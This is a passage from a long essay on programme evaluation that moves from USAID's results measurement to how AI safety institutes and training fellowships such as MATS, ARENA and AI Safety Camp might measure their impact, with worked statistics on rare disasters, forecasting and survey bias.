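Programmes also fail when nobody measures them, and the failure may go unnoticed for longer. In 1996 researchers in India found that 48% of teachers in the rural areas they surveyed were absent. In 2001 the government began a large programme to improve primary schools, with bigger budgets, more teachers and more training. Enrolment rose and many people considered the programme a great success. But when the researchers counted absent teachers again in 2008, their preliminary figure was still 48%, according to Pritchett and colleagues.

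Natsios says little about the failures of USAID's own target-setting, as his Australian reviewer acknowledged in the comments under Devpolicy's *USAID* (2010). One reader pointed out there that agencies always believe they are their own best regulators, although their record isn't very good. The reader also doubted that anyone knew much more about building the "capacity" of governments than they had thirty years earlier, despite many training courses and workshops. If that is right, leaving this kind of work unmeasured would mostly protect the consultants.

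Government reforms can sometimes be tested by experiment. In about 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads, the economist Benjamin Olken chose at random which projects were certain to be audited by the government. Engineers then estimated what each road should have cost. Missing spending was 8 percentage points lower in the audited villages, while inviting more villagers to meetings about the project made little difference on average. The success of the audits is awkward for critics of the counter-bureaucracy, though Natsios wanted to keep audits that catch theft, which are different from indicators that determine which projects get funded.

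USAID also tried to measure its effect on democracy, a much more diffuse goal than an honest road budget. While Natsios was in charge, it commissioned the political scientists Steven Finkel, Aníbal Pérez-Liñán and Mitchell Seligson to study two decades of its democracy programmes. They combined spending records with two widely used indexes of democracy, from Freedom House and the Polity IV project, to test whether countries that received more democracy aid became more democratic than their usual pattern of change would predict.

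Natsios reports that USAID's democracy aid had a positive and statistically significant effect on democracy, while other kinds of aid had no significant effect. Some of the effect appeared only a year or more after the money was spent. In the first stage of the work, covering 1990 to 2003, the researchers estimated that $10 million of democracy aid in a year would increase an average country's expected progress that year about fivefold. The gain is still small on the scale of the democracy index, because the progress expected in a single year is tiny.

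The study can't show which programmes worked. It also can't fully rule out that USAID spent more in countries where democracy was already about to improve, which would make the aid look more effective than it was. Still, it is better evidence than an officer's confidence that a programme worked or a count of election monitors trained.

Clemens and Demombynes concede that impact evaluation does more to help funders decide where to put their money than to help the people running a programme learn how to make it work.

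### The end of USAID

In the mid-2000s USAID lost much of its ability to do this kind of evaluation, just as its indicators were multiplying. Its evaluation centre had once asked hundreds of Asian farmers whether the advisers USAID paid for were useful. Most said no, and USAID ended the programme. Natsios had planned to revive the centre, but the next administrator abolished it and introduced 400 standard indicators, a number that grew to 1,100 by 2010.

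USAID adopted a new evaluation policy in 2011 and had cut its standard indicators to about 200 by 2016, although staff still used many others of their own. The pressure to produce reportable results remained. *Managing Better* (Honig 2020), a brief for aid officials, gives much the same diagnosis as before, that agencies tend to steer projects towards what is "measurable and reportable" because legislatures demand it.

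The Trump administration froze most foreign aid in January 2025. In March the Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, announced that the administration had cancelled 83% of USAID's programmes after a six-week review, and in July the State Department took over the rest. Six weeks is far too short to evaluate thousands of programmes. Years of careful reporting had not protected USAID. In 1999 researchers at George Mason University ranked its performance reports first among those of 24 federal agencies, yet Natsios notes that critics kept saying it couldn't show results. Better evaluations might not have saved it either, but they would have left a clearer record of which programmes were worth keeping.

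### Five warnings for AI safety bodies

An evaluator could check each of these warnings against a real institute, standards hub or training programme.

1. **Work may drift towards what is easy to count.** An evaluator can compare how staff spent their time in each of the last three years. If an institute tests more models every year while its slower work with ministries shrinks, someone should be able to give a reason other than that tests look good in an annual report.

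2. **A count may stop too early.** PEPFAR counted first visits to a clinic. The equivalent for AISI would be to count weaknesses reported to developers without checking whether the fixes still held in the next model. A training programme makes the same mistake if it counts fellows' first jobs and loses touch with them after that.

3. **Agreements may exist only on paper.** For each agreement with an AI company, an evaluator can ask how many models the institute received before release, how many days it had to test them, and what the company changed as a result. An institute with six agreements and one early test resembles the courthouse in the Solomon Islands.

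4. **A growing field makes everyone look effective.** Suppose that the share of British firms using an AI standard rises from 10% to 25% after a standards hub opens, but rises from 10% to 20% in similar countries without one. The hub can claim at most about 5 points of the 15, and only if nothing else set Britain apart. Someone has to collect the starting figures, at home and abroad, before the hub opens.

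5. **Fixed targets suit AI testing badly.** AI changes so quickly that a plan for testing may be out of date within months. If Honig's findings carry over from fragile states, which nobody has tested, staff should be free to drop a target when a more dangerous ability appears. An evaluator can ask for the last time this happened. To guard against the abuse of that freedom, outside experts could review a random sample of such decisions each year.

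## How do you evaluate protection against a disaster that has not happened?

Evaluators of school and farming programmes can count absent teachers or weigh maize, but the disasters that a safety institute is meant to prevent are so rare that evaluators can learn little from counting them.

### What ten quiet years are worth

Suppose a country faces a 2% risk of a serious AI disaster each year, and a good safety institute would halve it to 1%. A minister thinks the institute is equally likely to work this well or to do nothing. Ten years then pass without a disaster. The chance of this is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%, if the institute works, and 0.98¹⁰, or about 81.7%, if it does nothing. A decade without a disaster is therefore only about 1.11 times as likely if the institute works (90.4 divided by 81.7), so the minister's confidence that it works should rise from 50% to about 53%. Raising it to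 95% would take about 290 years without a disaster.

One disaster during the ten years should lower the minister's confidence from 50% to only about 35%, because even with a working institute about one decade in ten would contain a disaster.

Comparing countries that have institutes with countries that don't would take too long to show whether institutes prevent disasters. If institutes cut the yearly risk from 2% to 1%, researchers would need about 2,300 country-years with an institute and another 2,300 without one to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. (The usual formula is 7.85 × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) ÷ 0.01², where 7.85 is a constant for 80% power and a 5% risk of a false alarm.) The ten or so countries that have institutes would take about 230 years to supply the first group. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same and that disasters in different countries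 are independent. Independence is unlikely when the countries all use the same AI models.

Statisticians use the "rule of three" to work out how much they can infer from a clean record. If nothing has gone wrong in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the chance of failure in each trial is about 3/n. The exact limit is the failure chance p that would leave a 5% probability of n clean trials, so it solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The approximation is rough for ten trials, where the exact limit is 26%. So a decade without a disaster can't rule out a yearly risk of 25%, and ruling out a risk above 1% would take about 300 years without one.

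The rule is more useful for tests that evaluators can repeat. If testers try 300 ways of getting a model to help with an attack and all of them fail, the success rate for attempts of that kind is probably below 1%. That may still be too high. A criminal with a 1% chance per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and may also think of methods that the testers didn't.

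### The record in counter-terrorism

Governments have spent heavily on preventing rare terrorist attacks, so counter-terrorism is a good place to see how evaluators have handled this problem. *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies* (Lum, Kennedy and Sherley, 2006) searched more than 20,000 reports on terrorism for evaluations. Only 354 showed any hint of one. On closer reading, 80 seemed to involve a minimal evaluation, and 21 used at least a weak test to connect a programme with a result.

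Only ten studies met the reviewers' design standard, which required a study to compare cases with and without the measure, control statistically for other influences, or test whether a trend changed when the measure began. This standard is roughly the middle of a five-point scale on which a randomised trial scores 5. The reviewers kept seven of the ten. They dropped three medical studies, including one that tested a nerve gas treatment on monkeys, because three papers couldn't represent medical research on such threats.

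Many of the rejected studies didn't test whether a programme worked. Some were news articles about people who claimed that it did, and others were surveys of how effective people felt it was. American spending on homeland security outside the defence department rose from $9 billion in 2000 to $32 billion in 2005. The reviewers couldn't see classified evaluations, and their search ended in 2004, so seven isn't the current total of qualifying studies.

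The seven studies still produced some useful results. Airports introduced metal detectors in 1973, and hijackings fell. Evaluators could detect the drop because hijackings were then common enough to count. But terrorists may have switched to other attacks, such as bombings and hostage-taking, so counting only hijackings could exaggerate the benefit. An AI safety institute that counted only the misuse of one company's models could exaggerate its benefit in the same way. Fortifying embassies didn't appear to reduce attacks on them. Military retaliation, such as the American raid on Libya in 1986, was followed by more attacks in the short run, so an expensive measure can do harm that nobody will notice without an evaluation.

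### Near misses

When a disaster is too rare to count, evaluators can look for a more frequent event that comes before it. Airline crashes are rare, but aircraft come dangerously close to each other much more often. In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report such events in confidence to NASA, which runs the reporting system because it has no power to punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish them, gives them limited immunity for reporting.

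Near misses can be common. The US National Transportation Safety Board analysed 944,179 commercial operations at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport between October 2021 and December 2024, the public radio station WFDD reported. The board found 15,214 occasions when a commercial aeroplane and a helicopter came close to each other. In 85 of these, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically, which is about 26 very close encounters a year. If a new rule halved that rate, an evaluator who compared the two years before the rule with the two years after it would have a better than 80% chance of detecting the change.

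Nobody had made that change by 29 January 2025, when an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near the airport, killing all 67 people on board. The data on close encounters came from a voluntary reporting system that the "FAA could have used any time", the NTSB's chair told reporters, according to FlightGlobal. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* concluded that the FAA had neither analysed the data sufficiently nor acted promptly, despite warnings from its own local controllers. The near misses were good evidence of the danger, but they gave no protection because the FAA didn't act on them.

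The number of reports can also mislead. The Washington Examiner reported that a witness at an NTSB hearing said staff feared retaliation and managers often discouraged reports because they made the facility look bad. A rise in reports may therefore mean that flying has become more dangerous or that staff have become more willing to report problems. Automatic records avoid this problem, but the army had no programme to monitor flight data from its helicopters near major airports and failed to notice that they routinely flew above the permitted altitude.

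AI has no comparable source of data. Two of the best-known collections, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor, rely largely on news reports. Evaluators can use them to see which kinds of harm reach the public, find cases worth studying in detail, and spot failures that recur at several companies. But they can't calculate a rate of failure, because nobody knows how many uses of AI the incidents came from. Suppose that recorded incidents rise from 200 to 300 in a year while the use of AI doubles. Recorded incidents per use have fallen by a quarter, but the true rate may not have fallen if journalists also reported a smaller share of incidents.

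The collections also leave out most of the near misses that matter to an AI safety institute. A newspaper may report a fraud that used a faked voice, but if a model almost gives a would-be attacker a usable recipe for a weapon, the only trace may be in the developer's logs. Legal reporting duties don't fully close this gap. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by the harm that resulted, which usually excludes near misses.

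Developers could instead report in confidence to a neutral body how many conversations they had checked and how often users got past a safeguard. An evaluator could then see whether the rate fell after an institute gave advice. The evaluator would still need evidence that these events were related to real attacks. Most people who get past a safeguard are probably just curious, and a fall in their number might not mean that fewer dangerous people got through.

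### Exercises and stress tests

Governments can also simulate an emergency. In an exercise, officials act out their response to an invented attack or epidemic. A stress test checks how a system would cope. For instance, bank regulators calculate whether a bank would survive a deep recession, and AISI's testers attack a model's safeguards to see whether they hold.

Both can reveal weaknesses, but those weaknesses may go unfixed. In 2016 British officials rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that the country's plans could not cope with a severe one. Many of the gaps remained when COVID-19 arrived.

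A test's value also depends on the scenarios it includes. In July 2011 the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed a European stress test that didn't include a government defaulting on its debt. Three months later Belgium and France had to rescue it, partly because lenders worried about its Greek bonds. Similarly, an AI model that withstands a set of known attacks may fail against one that wasn't tested.

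An evaluator can run the same disaster exercise many times, which is impossible with a real disaster. Suppose 40 teams of officials face the same simulated cyberattack on hospitals, and an AI safety institute advises 20 of them, chosen at random. If the advised teams take three hours on average to warn the hospitals, the others take nine, and the gap is too large to be chance, the advice made the teams faster. This randomised trial can't show that ministers would read the advice in a real crisis, or that attackers would behave as the scenario assumed. Repeating the exercise a year later would show whether officials had fixed the problems it exposed.

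### The Global Health Security Index

Preparedness scores have had a much harsher test, because a pandemic began within months of a prominent one being published. In October 2019 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the Economist Intelligence Unit launched the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. According to CIDRAP's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps*, the project took two and a half years, and researchers answered 140 questions from public sources. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. The average was about 40, and the three organisations concluded that no country was fully prepared.

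The United States led four of the six categories. Its worst result was 19th place for "risk environment", which covers political, social and economic conditions that make a country vulnerable.

The first results were poor. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) compared both scores with COVID-19 deaths per million people up to July 2020. Countries with higher index scores tended to have more deaths, although the correlation was weak (0.31, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The Joint External Evaluation, an assessment linked to the World Health Organization (WHO), did no better. In a model that included other characteristics of countries, neither score predicted deaths, but each extra percentage point of people aged 65 or over was associated with a 10% higher death rate. The index was also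 a poor predictor of how soon a country found its first case. Air travel from China explained most of the variation in that timing, once the researchers had excluded Nepal as an outlier.

These comparisons had serious flaws. Countries with good laboratories identify more of their COVID-19 deaths, and rich countries tend to score well and have older populations. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* (Markovic, Salom and colleagues, 2022) attributed the odd result largely to misclassified deaths, older populations and earlier epidemics.

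Whether the index looked useful also depended on the date of the evaluation. *The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) compared scores with death rates in major EU countries and the UK. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates (a correlation of +0.52). The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, so countries with higher scores tended to have lower death rates.

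Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both age and under-reporting in 183 countries. They used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number, because these include deaths never recorded as COVID-19. They divided each country's excess deaths by the number of people who would have died if each age group had died at the American rate. A country with 5,000 excess deaths where its age profile implied 10,000 would get a ratio of 0.5. The correlation with the index was 0.11 before this age adjustment, too weak to distinguish from zero, and −0.39 after it. The relationship held after adjusting for income. Each additional 5 points on the index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower, against a world average of 1.79.

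*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, published in 2024, shows the effect of each correction separately. Three hundred days after a country's first case, each additional 10% on the preparedness index was associated with 3% more reported deaths. The association changed to 7% fewer deaths after correcting for incomplete data, and to 10% fewer after also correcting for age. Only the last result was on the edge of statistical significance.

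Ledesma and colleagues' evidence doesn't establish their conclusion that preparing for pandemics reduces deaths. The relationship between countries' scores on a preparedness index and their death rates disappeared when the team replaced its own estimates of excess deaths with those of the WHO or *The Economist*. Many countries don't register deaths reliably, so all three sets of estimates depend on modelling, and whether the index predicts deaths depends on which model is right. Some members of the team had also helped to create the index.

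The detailed results cast doubt on the index as a measure of protection. The category most closely related to deaths was the risk environment (−0.59), and within it the effectiveness of government (−0.60), which is not a pandemic programme. The score for exercising response plans had no significant relationship with deaths, but it measured only a country's record of holding exercises, not what officials learned from them. The United States, still first on the index, had the 41st lowest death ratio among 57 rich countries. Iceland, Australia and New Zealand, which can control their borders more easily than most countries, did far better.

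Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, avoided much of the modelling by studying only the 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Countries with higher scores on the index had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. But when they separated advanced from emerging economies, the relationship weakened and in most years was no longer statistically significant. They suggest the index is better as a sign of a country's general capacity than as a predictor of deaths among similar countries. Splitting 59 countries into two groups makes a modest effect harder to detect, so preparation may still have helped.

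An AI preparedness index could award points for having a safety institute, legal access to models and an emergency plan. It would be harder to test than the health index. COVID-19 struck nearly every country, which gave researchers many comparisons, and after six years they still disagree about the health index. A single AI disaster in one or two countries would give them almost no comparisons. Governments could also raise their scores by setting up institutes that do little, just as Uganda earned nearly full marks for its anti-corruption laws. The health index was meant to help countries find gaps, and an AI index could reasonably do that too.

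### Asking forecasters

An evaluator can also ask forecasters how likely a serious AI disaster is by 2035 if the institute stays open, and how likely if it closes. If the median answers are 5% and 6%, and the disaster would cost £100 billion, the institute reduces the expected loss by £1 billion. That figure depends on a difference that nobody can check, because only one of the two futures will happen.

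The evaluator should specify in the question that the institute closes for a reason unrelated to AI risk, such as a general budget cut. Otherwise, forecasters may take into account that a government might close its institute because AI had turned out to be safer than people feared. Those who do will give a lower risk for the future without an institute, and the institute will look harmful.

Small probabilities are also hard to check. If a forecaster says 1% and the true chance is 2%, an evaluator would need about 1,000 such resolved forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting the error. The best available evidence is therefore forecasters' record on AI questions that have already been resolved.

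Forecasters predicted AI progress in 2025 fairly well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared a survey's median forecasts with the actual results on several benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI. The forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. But respondents underestimated progress by 20 percentage points on Cybench, a cybersecurity test that is the most relevant of these benchmarks for predicting misuse.

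Forecasts that ran into 2026 did worse. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In August 2025 Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have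 solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

One unexpected acceleration in AI progress could account for most of these misses, so they aren't independent. But most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now, which suggests that they may predict the consequences of AI better than its abilities. The risk of a disaster depends on both. An evaluator who consults superforecasters because of their general record may get risk estimates that are too low, and may then undervalue an institute that reduces the risk.

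Forecasts are more useful for events that happen often and soon. For example, before an institute begins reporting weaknesses to developers, forecasters could predict what share the developers would fix within 90 days without its reports. If the forecast was 40% and developers fixed 70% of 100 weaknesses in a year, the difference would be worth investigating. Forecasters could make the same prediction for developers that the institute doesn't advise, so that the evaluator could check whether the forecasts were too pessimistic in general.

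## What do training programmes' own figures show?

Training programmes should be easier to evaluate than safety institutes, because evaluators can compare alumni with rejected applicants and follow many of both groups' careers online. In 2026 Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety and had no stake in any programme, looked at how 17 training programmes report their results. She estimated that at least $70 million had gone into such programmes.

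### What 17 programmes publish

Thomas-Walters's list of 17 programmes included MATS, the Anthropic Fellows and AI Safety Camp, which started in 2018 and is probably the oldest. She used AI to find each programme's claims, then checked every figure against the live web page.

| What the programme publishes | Programmes, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group, or a follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
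| Outcome measures that it fixed before a cohort began | 0 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Limitations, next to the headline figure | 2 |
| A full cost per outcome, overheads included | 1 |

Programmes that discussed what would have happened without them relied on asking their own participants.

A programme that doesn't fix its measures in advance can report only the flattering ones. If it has five unrelated measures to choose from, and each has a 20% chance of looking good by luck, the chance that at least one looks good is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The zero in this row slightly understates the record of ARENA, a five-week course in London that teaches the machine learning needed for AI safety work. ARENA has judged its last three cohorts by the same four criteria, such as whether participants gained skills. But it didn't say what result would count as failure, and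 it declared all three cohorts successful.

The audit covers only what programmes publish. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without releasing the results. So the audit's zeros mean that outsiders can't check the programmes' effects, though someone may have studied them privately. Kidd also said that MATS was working on an updated impact analysis.

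Thomas-Walters thought that the organisations with the most money shared the fewest details, though seventeen programmes are too few to settle the point. Kairos, for example, had just raised $50 million with what it called a "shallow retrospective" of about 80 people. AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only programme to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. Kidd said the camp needed one because its fundraising had gone badly. But he added that MATS has the most money of these programmes and tries to share a lot of data, and Thomas-Walters herself counted it among the most transparent.

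The highest success rates tend to appear in advertisements. LASR Labs, which runs a research fellowship in London, told prospective applicants that 90% of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security. The Talos Fellowship gave a figure of 58 of 83 alumni in an appeal for donations, and MATS gave a figure of about 80% in a call for applicants. These figures may well be accurate, but they only show where alumni ended up and don't measure how much the programmes helped them get there.

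### Who answers the survey

In 2024 MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes and got 72 replies, a response rate of 46%, which implies about 157 alumni. Of those who replied, 56 people (78%) said they were working on AI alignment. From the survey alone, the share of all alumni working on alignment could be anywhere from 36%, if none of those who didn't reply were, to 90%, if all of them were. The true share was probably below 78%, because people with good news are probably more willing to reply.

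The definition of success matters as much. The 78% consists of 49% who had a job or internship in alignment and 29% who were doing research independently, so an evaluator who counted only jobs and internships would have reported 49%.

MATS's next alumni survey dates from the third quarter of 2025. The results appear in MATS (2026), as part of a long analysis of how the fellowship selects people. The website names no author or publisher, but the analysis very likely comes from someone working at or for MATS, because it draws on internal application records and recommends changes for the next cohort. It reads like working notes rather than the promised impact report.

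The analysis uses 106 of the survey's 123 respondents, spread over nine cohorts with 4 to 20 in each. In one cohort, all four respondents had published and received funding, so one different answer would have cut the publication or funding rate from 100% to 75%.

MATS's figures for employers look wrong. In cohort 8.1, 94% of respondents are listed as having worked at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced models), so nearly every respondent would have to count in both groups. The accompanying text gives a range of 50% to over 80% for AI safety organisations. Neither version is reliable enough to quote until MATS explains the difference.

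The text and the table also differ on how the fellowship helped. According to the text, alumni mostly named professional connections and a stronger CV. In the table, the most common answer is better research or technical skills, with 32 mentions, followed by a stronger CV with 30, connections with 24 and a mentor's reference with 21. The difference between 32 and 30 is trivial, and the text is right only if CVs, connections and references are counted together, which gives 75 mentions. That total is still useful, because a fellowship that mainly makes people look employable may help them win jobs that equally able people would have filled.

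MATS also tracks its alumni's publications, which allows a rare check on who answers its survey. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* (2026) lists 295 alumni from the eight cohorts from 5.0 to 8.1. The survey analysis includes 96 people from those cohorts, about a third. In the four older cohorts, 82% of survey respondents had published (27 of 33), compared with 71% of everyone on the list (90 of 126). The gap could mean that successful alumni are more likely to answer, but with so few respondents it could also be chance.

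In the four newer cohorts the difference is reversed, with 54% of survey respondents having published against 67% of people on the list. This is probably because the list is more recent than the survey, so people had had more time to publish. The introduction to MATS (2026) advises readers to treat the survey as an upper bound on MATS's impact, but the survey underestimated publications in the newer cohorts.

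BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses and has raised $35 million, says that 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months. Thomas-Walters found no definition of such a role, no number of graduates and no description of the method. If, for example, 30% of graduates answered a survey and 25% of those reported such roles, BlueDot knows of them for only 7.5% of all graduates. If it traced every graduate, 25% could be impressive.

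A programme with a low placement rate can have a larger effect than one with a high rate. Suppose that 10% of BlueDot's graduates and 80% of LASR's fellows would have found such work anyway. BlueDot would then have added 15 people for every 100 it taught, and LASR only 10.

### Asking people what would have happened

Surveys often ask alumni to judge for themselves what would have happened without the programme. In MATS's 2024 survey, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the fellowship. Kidd cited this figure in reply to the audit. The share working on alignment is also 78%, but this is a coincidence.

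The figure is hard to use because it combines "possibly" and "probably". Suppose that "possibly" means a 30% chance and "probably" a 75% chance. Of 100 publications, MATS would be responsible for about 23 if all 78 people had answered "possibly", and about 59 if all had answered "probably". The most common kind of publication was a post on the online forum LessWrong, which takes far less work than a conference paper. Fewer people said that MATS sped up their publication: 14% said it did so by one to six months, and 10% by more than six.

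Alumni can know that a fellowship helped them without knowing what they would have done otherwise. They may be grateful to it, and they may imagine they would have done nothing instead when they would really have joined another fellowship. Many people pass through several programmes. One researcher, commenting on the assessment of AI Safety Camp, described joining the camp just after leaving a job, taking an introductory AI safety course at the same time, and then doing two rounds of MATS. Each of these programmes could count that researcher's career as a success.

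The same problem arises with organisations such as Apollo Research. Its chief executive credits MATS with the organisation's existence, but AI Safety Camp's organisers also list two of Apollo's founders among their alumni. Both programmes may have been necessary, so both claims may be fair, but a funder who adds them up will count Apollo twice.

Participants can also underrate a programme. On average, the 26 people who finished ARENA's summer 2026 course thought that learning the material alone would have taken them about 9.6 weeks instead of five. One said the real benefit was "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". Without the course, this person might not have studied the material at all.

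ARENA also asks participants to rate their own skills out of ten. In summer 2026 the average rating rose from 3.0 to 6.0 for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it, and from 3.7 to 7.3 for designing tests of AI models. Most people would improve at something they studied full-time for a week, so the rise shows little about whether ARENA teaches better than the alternatives. People can also judge their own skills differently as they learn. After the autumn 2025 course, ARENA reported that some participants had realised only later how little they knew at the start. Their first ratings were therefore too high, which made the gain look too small. ARENA already gives applicants a coding test, and an equivalent test at the end would be better evidence than a second self-rating.

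These surveys are more useful for improving a course than for proving its impact. Participants thought the material from the week on testing models would have taken them only 1.3 weeks to learn alone, against 3.3 weeks for the reinforcement learning material. Around ten of the 26 criticised the morning lectures, many because they felt rushed. ARENA can act on both findings without knowing what participants would have done without the course.

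### People who were already on their way

Programmes choose people who already care about AI safety, and ARENA's latest report shows how much this selection bias can matter. Six of the 26 participants (23%) had confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety by the end of the summer 2026 course, but ARENA discloses that all six had their offers before it began. Without that disclosure, readers could have credited the course with the jobs. Eight of the 26 had come straight from AI safety work or another fellowship.

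Six other participants were in hiring processes, and two of them said this was a direct result of being at ARENA. The report calls these two "counterfactual placements", although neither had yet been offered the job. Earlier reports are harder to interpret. ARENA counted eight confirmed offers in its fifth cohort and four in its sixth, but both totals include people who were continuing in safety work. At the end of the seventh cohort, ARENA reported that four of 29 participants were in hiring processes and that one of them credited the course.

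ARENA avoids missing replies by surveying all participants on the last day, but this is too early to show career outcomes. Thirteen of the 26 participants in the latest cohort were still applying for safety jobs or planning to apply.

MATS's surveys show signs of the same selection. In 2024, 30% of respondents said they would have joined the fellowship without a stipend. Thomas-Walters argues that people this motivated would probably have entered alignment research anyway, so MATS may be reporting its skill at choosing people as the effect of the programme. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because someone willing to work unpaid may still need a mentor or a reference to get a job.

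MATS gathered more direct evidence in the winter of 2023–24, when it asked its 63 scholars what they might have done instead of the programme. Independent alignment research without a mentor was mentioned by 24%, while 13% mentioned doing it with a mentor and 21% mentioned working at a technology company outside alignment. Scholars could choose several answers, so the percentages can't be added together.

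Kidd says that MATS exists mainly to speed talented people into AI safety careers, and that it deliberately picks the strongest applicants. By that standard, MATS can succeed even if most fellows would have entered the field eventually. But a placement rate is then the wrong measure, because it shows whether fellows entered the field, not how much sooner they did so because of MATS.

### Two more careful attempts

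AI Safety Camp forms small teams that work on a research project for a few weeks. Its organisers hired the consultancy Arb Research to assess it. Arb's directors had taken part in the camp and had friends in its community. Sam Holton investigated independently of the directors, but they and the camp's organisers could comment on the report before publication. One of the directors, Gavin Leech, also appears in the report as a typical example of a researcher who credited the camp with a pivotal role in their move into AI safety.

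Holton checked the publication records of 101 people from three online camps. He found 21 who first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting their camp project. He then removed those with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, which left eight people, or 7.9% of the 101, whose careers the camp had plausibly changed.

Holton also had survey replies from 24 of about 249 participants. Four of the 24 (17%) said that the camp was pivotal. If it was pivotal for nobody else, the share of all participants is 1.6%. Holton preferred the publication records and estimated the share at 5–10%, with 70% confidence.

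A camp for about 100 people costs between $60,000 and $300,000. If 5–10% of participants become new researchers, each new researcher costs between $6,000 and $60,000. Arb's headline range was $12,000 to $30,000, which compares well with the $53,000 a year that one fund typically paid people to train themselves. If 1.6% of participants become new researchers, each costs about $37,000 to $187,000, so whether camps compare well depends heavily on which percentage is right.

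Arb acknowledged other doubts. The camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety, so even those who seem to have changed course might have done so without it. Holton couldn't judge the quality of the new researchers' work, and if the field lacks money rather than people, producing more researchers won't advance it. Counting publications misses anyone who went into engineering or policy and never published.

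In a discussion after the report came out, Arb tried converting its estimate into years of research. At $30,000 a researcher and ten years' work each, $1 million would fund 333 years. Discounting future years by 20% annually and assuming that only half the researchers would become scientists reduced the total to about 75.

ML4Good offers free eight-day residential bootcamps for people who want to work on AI risk, in either technical or policy roles. Soon after Thomas-Walters's audit, it published an assessment it had written for a funding application, and said the audit had prompted it to publish (ML4Good, 2026). It disclosed its survey's response rate, estimated the outcomes of people who hadn't replied, gave a full cost per outcome and listed its caveats. It chose its measures before the survey, though not before the courses ran. It still had no comparison group, but said it would aim to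 follow up rejected applicants for its next cohort.

### From 75% to 17%

An invented example shows how much these biases can matter together. A fellowship has 200 alumni, and 80 answer its survey. Of those 80, 60 work in AI safety, so the fellowship advertises a 75% placement rate.

The fellowship then asks the 60 whether they would be in the field without it, and 42 say "possibly not" or "probably not". If the respondents are typical and are right about this, the fellowship created 42 careers for every 80 alumni, or 105 in all.

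An evaluator then looks up the 120 people who didn't reply and finds that 54 of them, or 45%, work in AI safety. The true placement rate is therefore 114 out of 200, or 57%.

Finally, the evaluator estimates that 40% of similar people enter the field without a fellowship, which would be 80 of the 200. On that estimate, the fellowship added 34 people, which is 17% of its alumni and about a third of the 105 it might have claimed. It may also have helped some of the 80 start sooner.

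The answer depends on two assumptions. This table shows the percentage of alumni that the fellowship added for different values of each.

| Share of non-respondents in AI safety | 30% would have entered anyway | 40% would have | 50% would have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 18 | 8 | −2 |
| 45% | 27 | 17 | 7 |
| 60% | 36 | 26 | 16 |

A negative result would mean that the fellowship put more people off than it brought in. This is unlikely but possible, since one respondent to MATS's 2024 survey said the experience had left them feeling out of place in the field and slowed their involvement.

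A researcher with a list of names could find out within days, mostly from public profiles, what share of non-respondents entered the field. The share of alumni who would have entered it without the programme is much harder to find, because surveys of alumni can't measure it. Thomas-Walters proposes estimating it from applicants who narrowly missed a place.

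## Which studies would show whether a training programme changed careers and enlarged the field?

Evaluators have five main ways to estimate how many careers a fellowship changed by comparing fellows with similar people. The more convincing ones tend to need more people or more cooperation from the programme. None of them shows whether the field grew, because a fellow may have taken a job that an equally good person would otherwise have filled, so evaluators have to study employers to find out.

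### An example and an outcome

The example below is a fellowship the size of the tenth round of MATS, in summer 2026, but its career results are invented. MATS received about 2,200 applications. It used language models to screen out people who clearly fell short and to grade the rest on research, technical and soft skills. The top 600 or so then applied to particular mentors, who ranked them, and about 120 people received offers.

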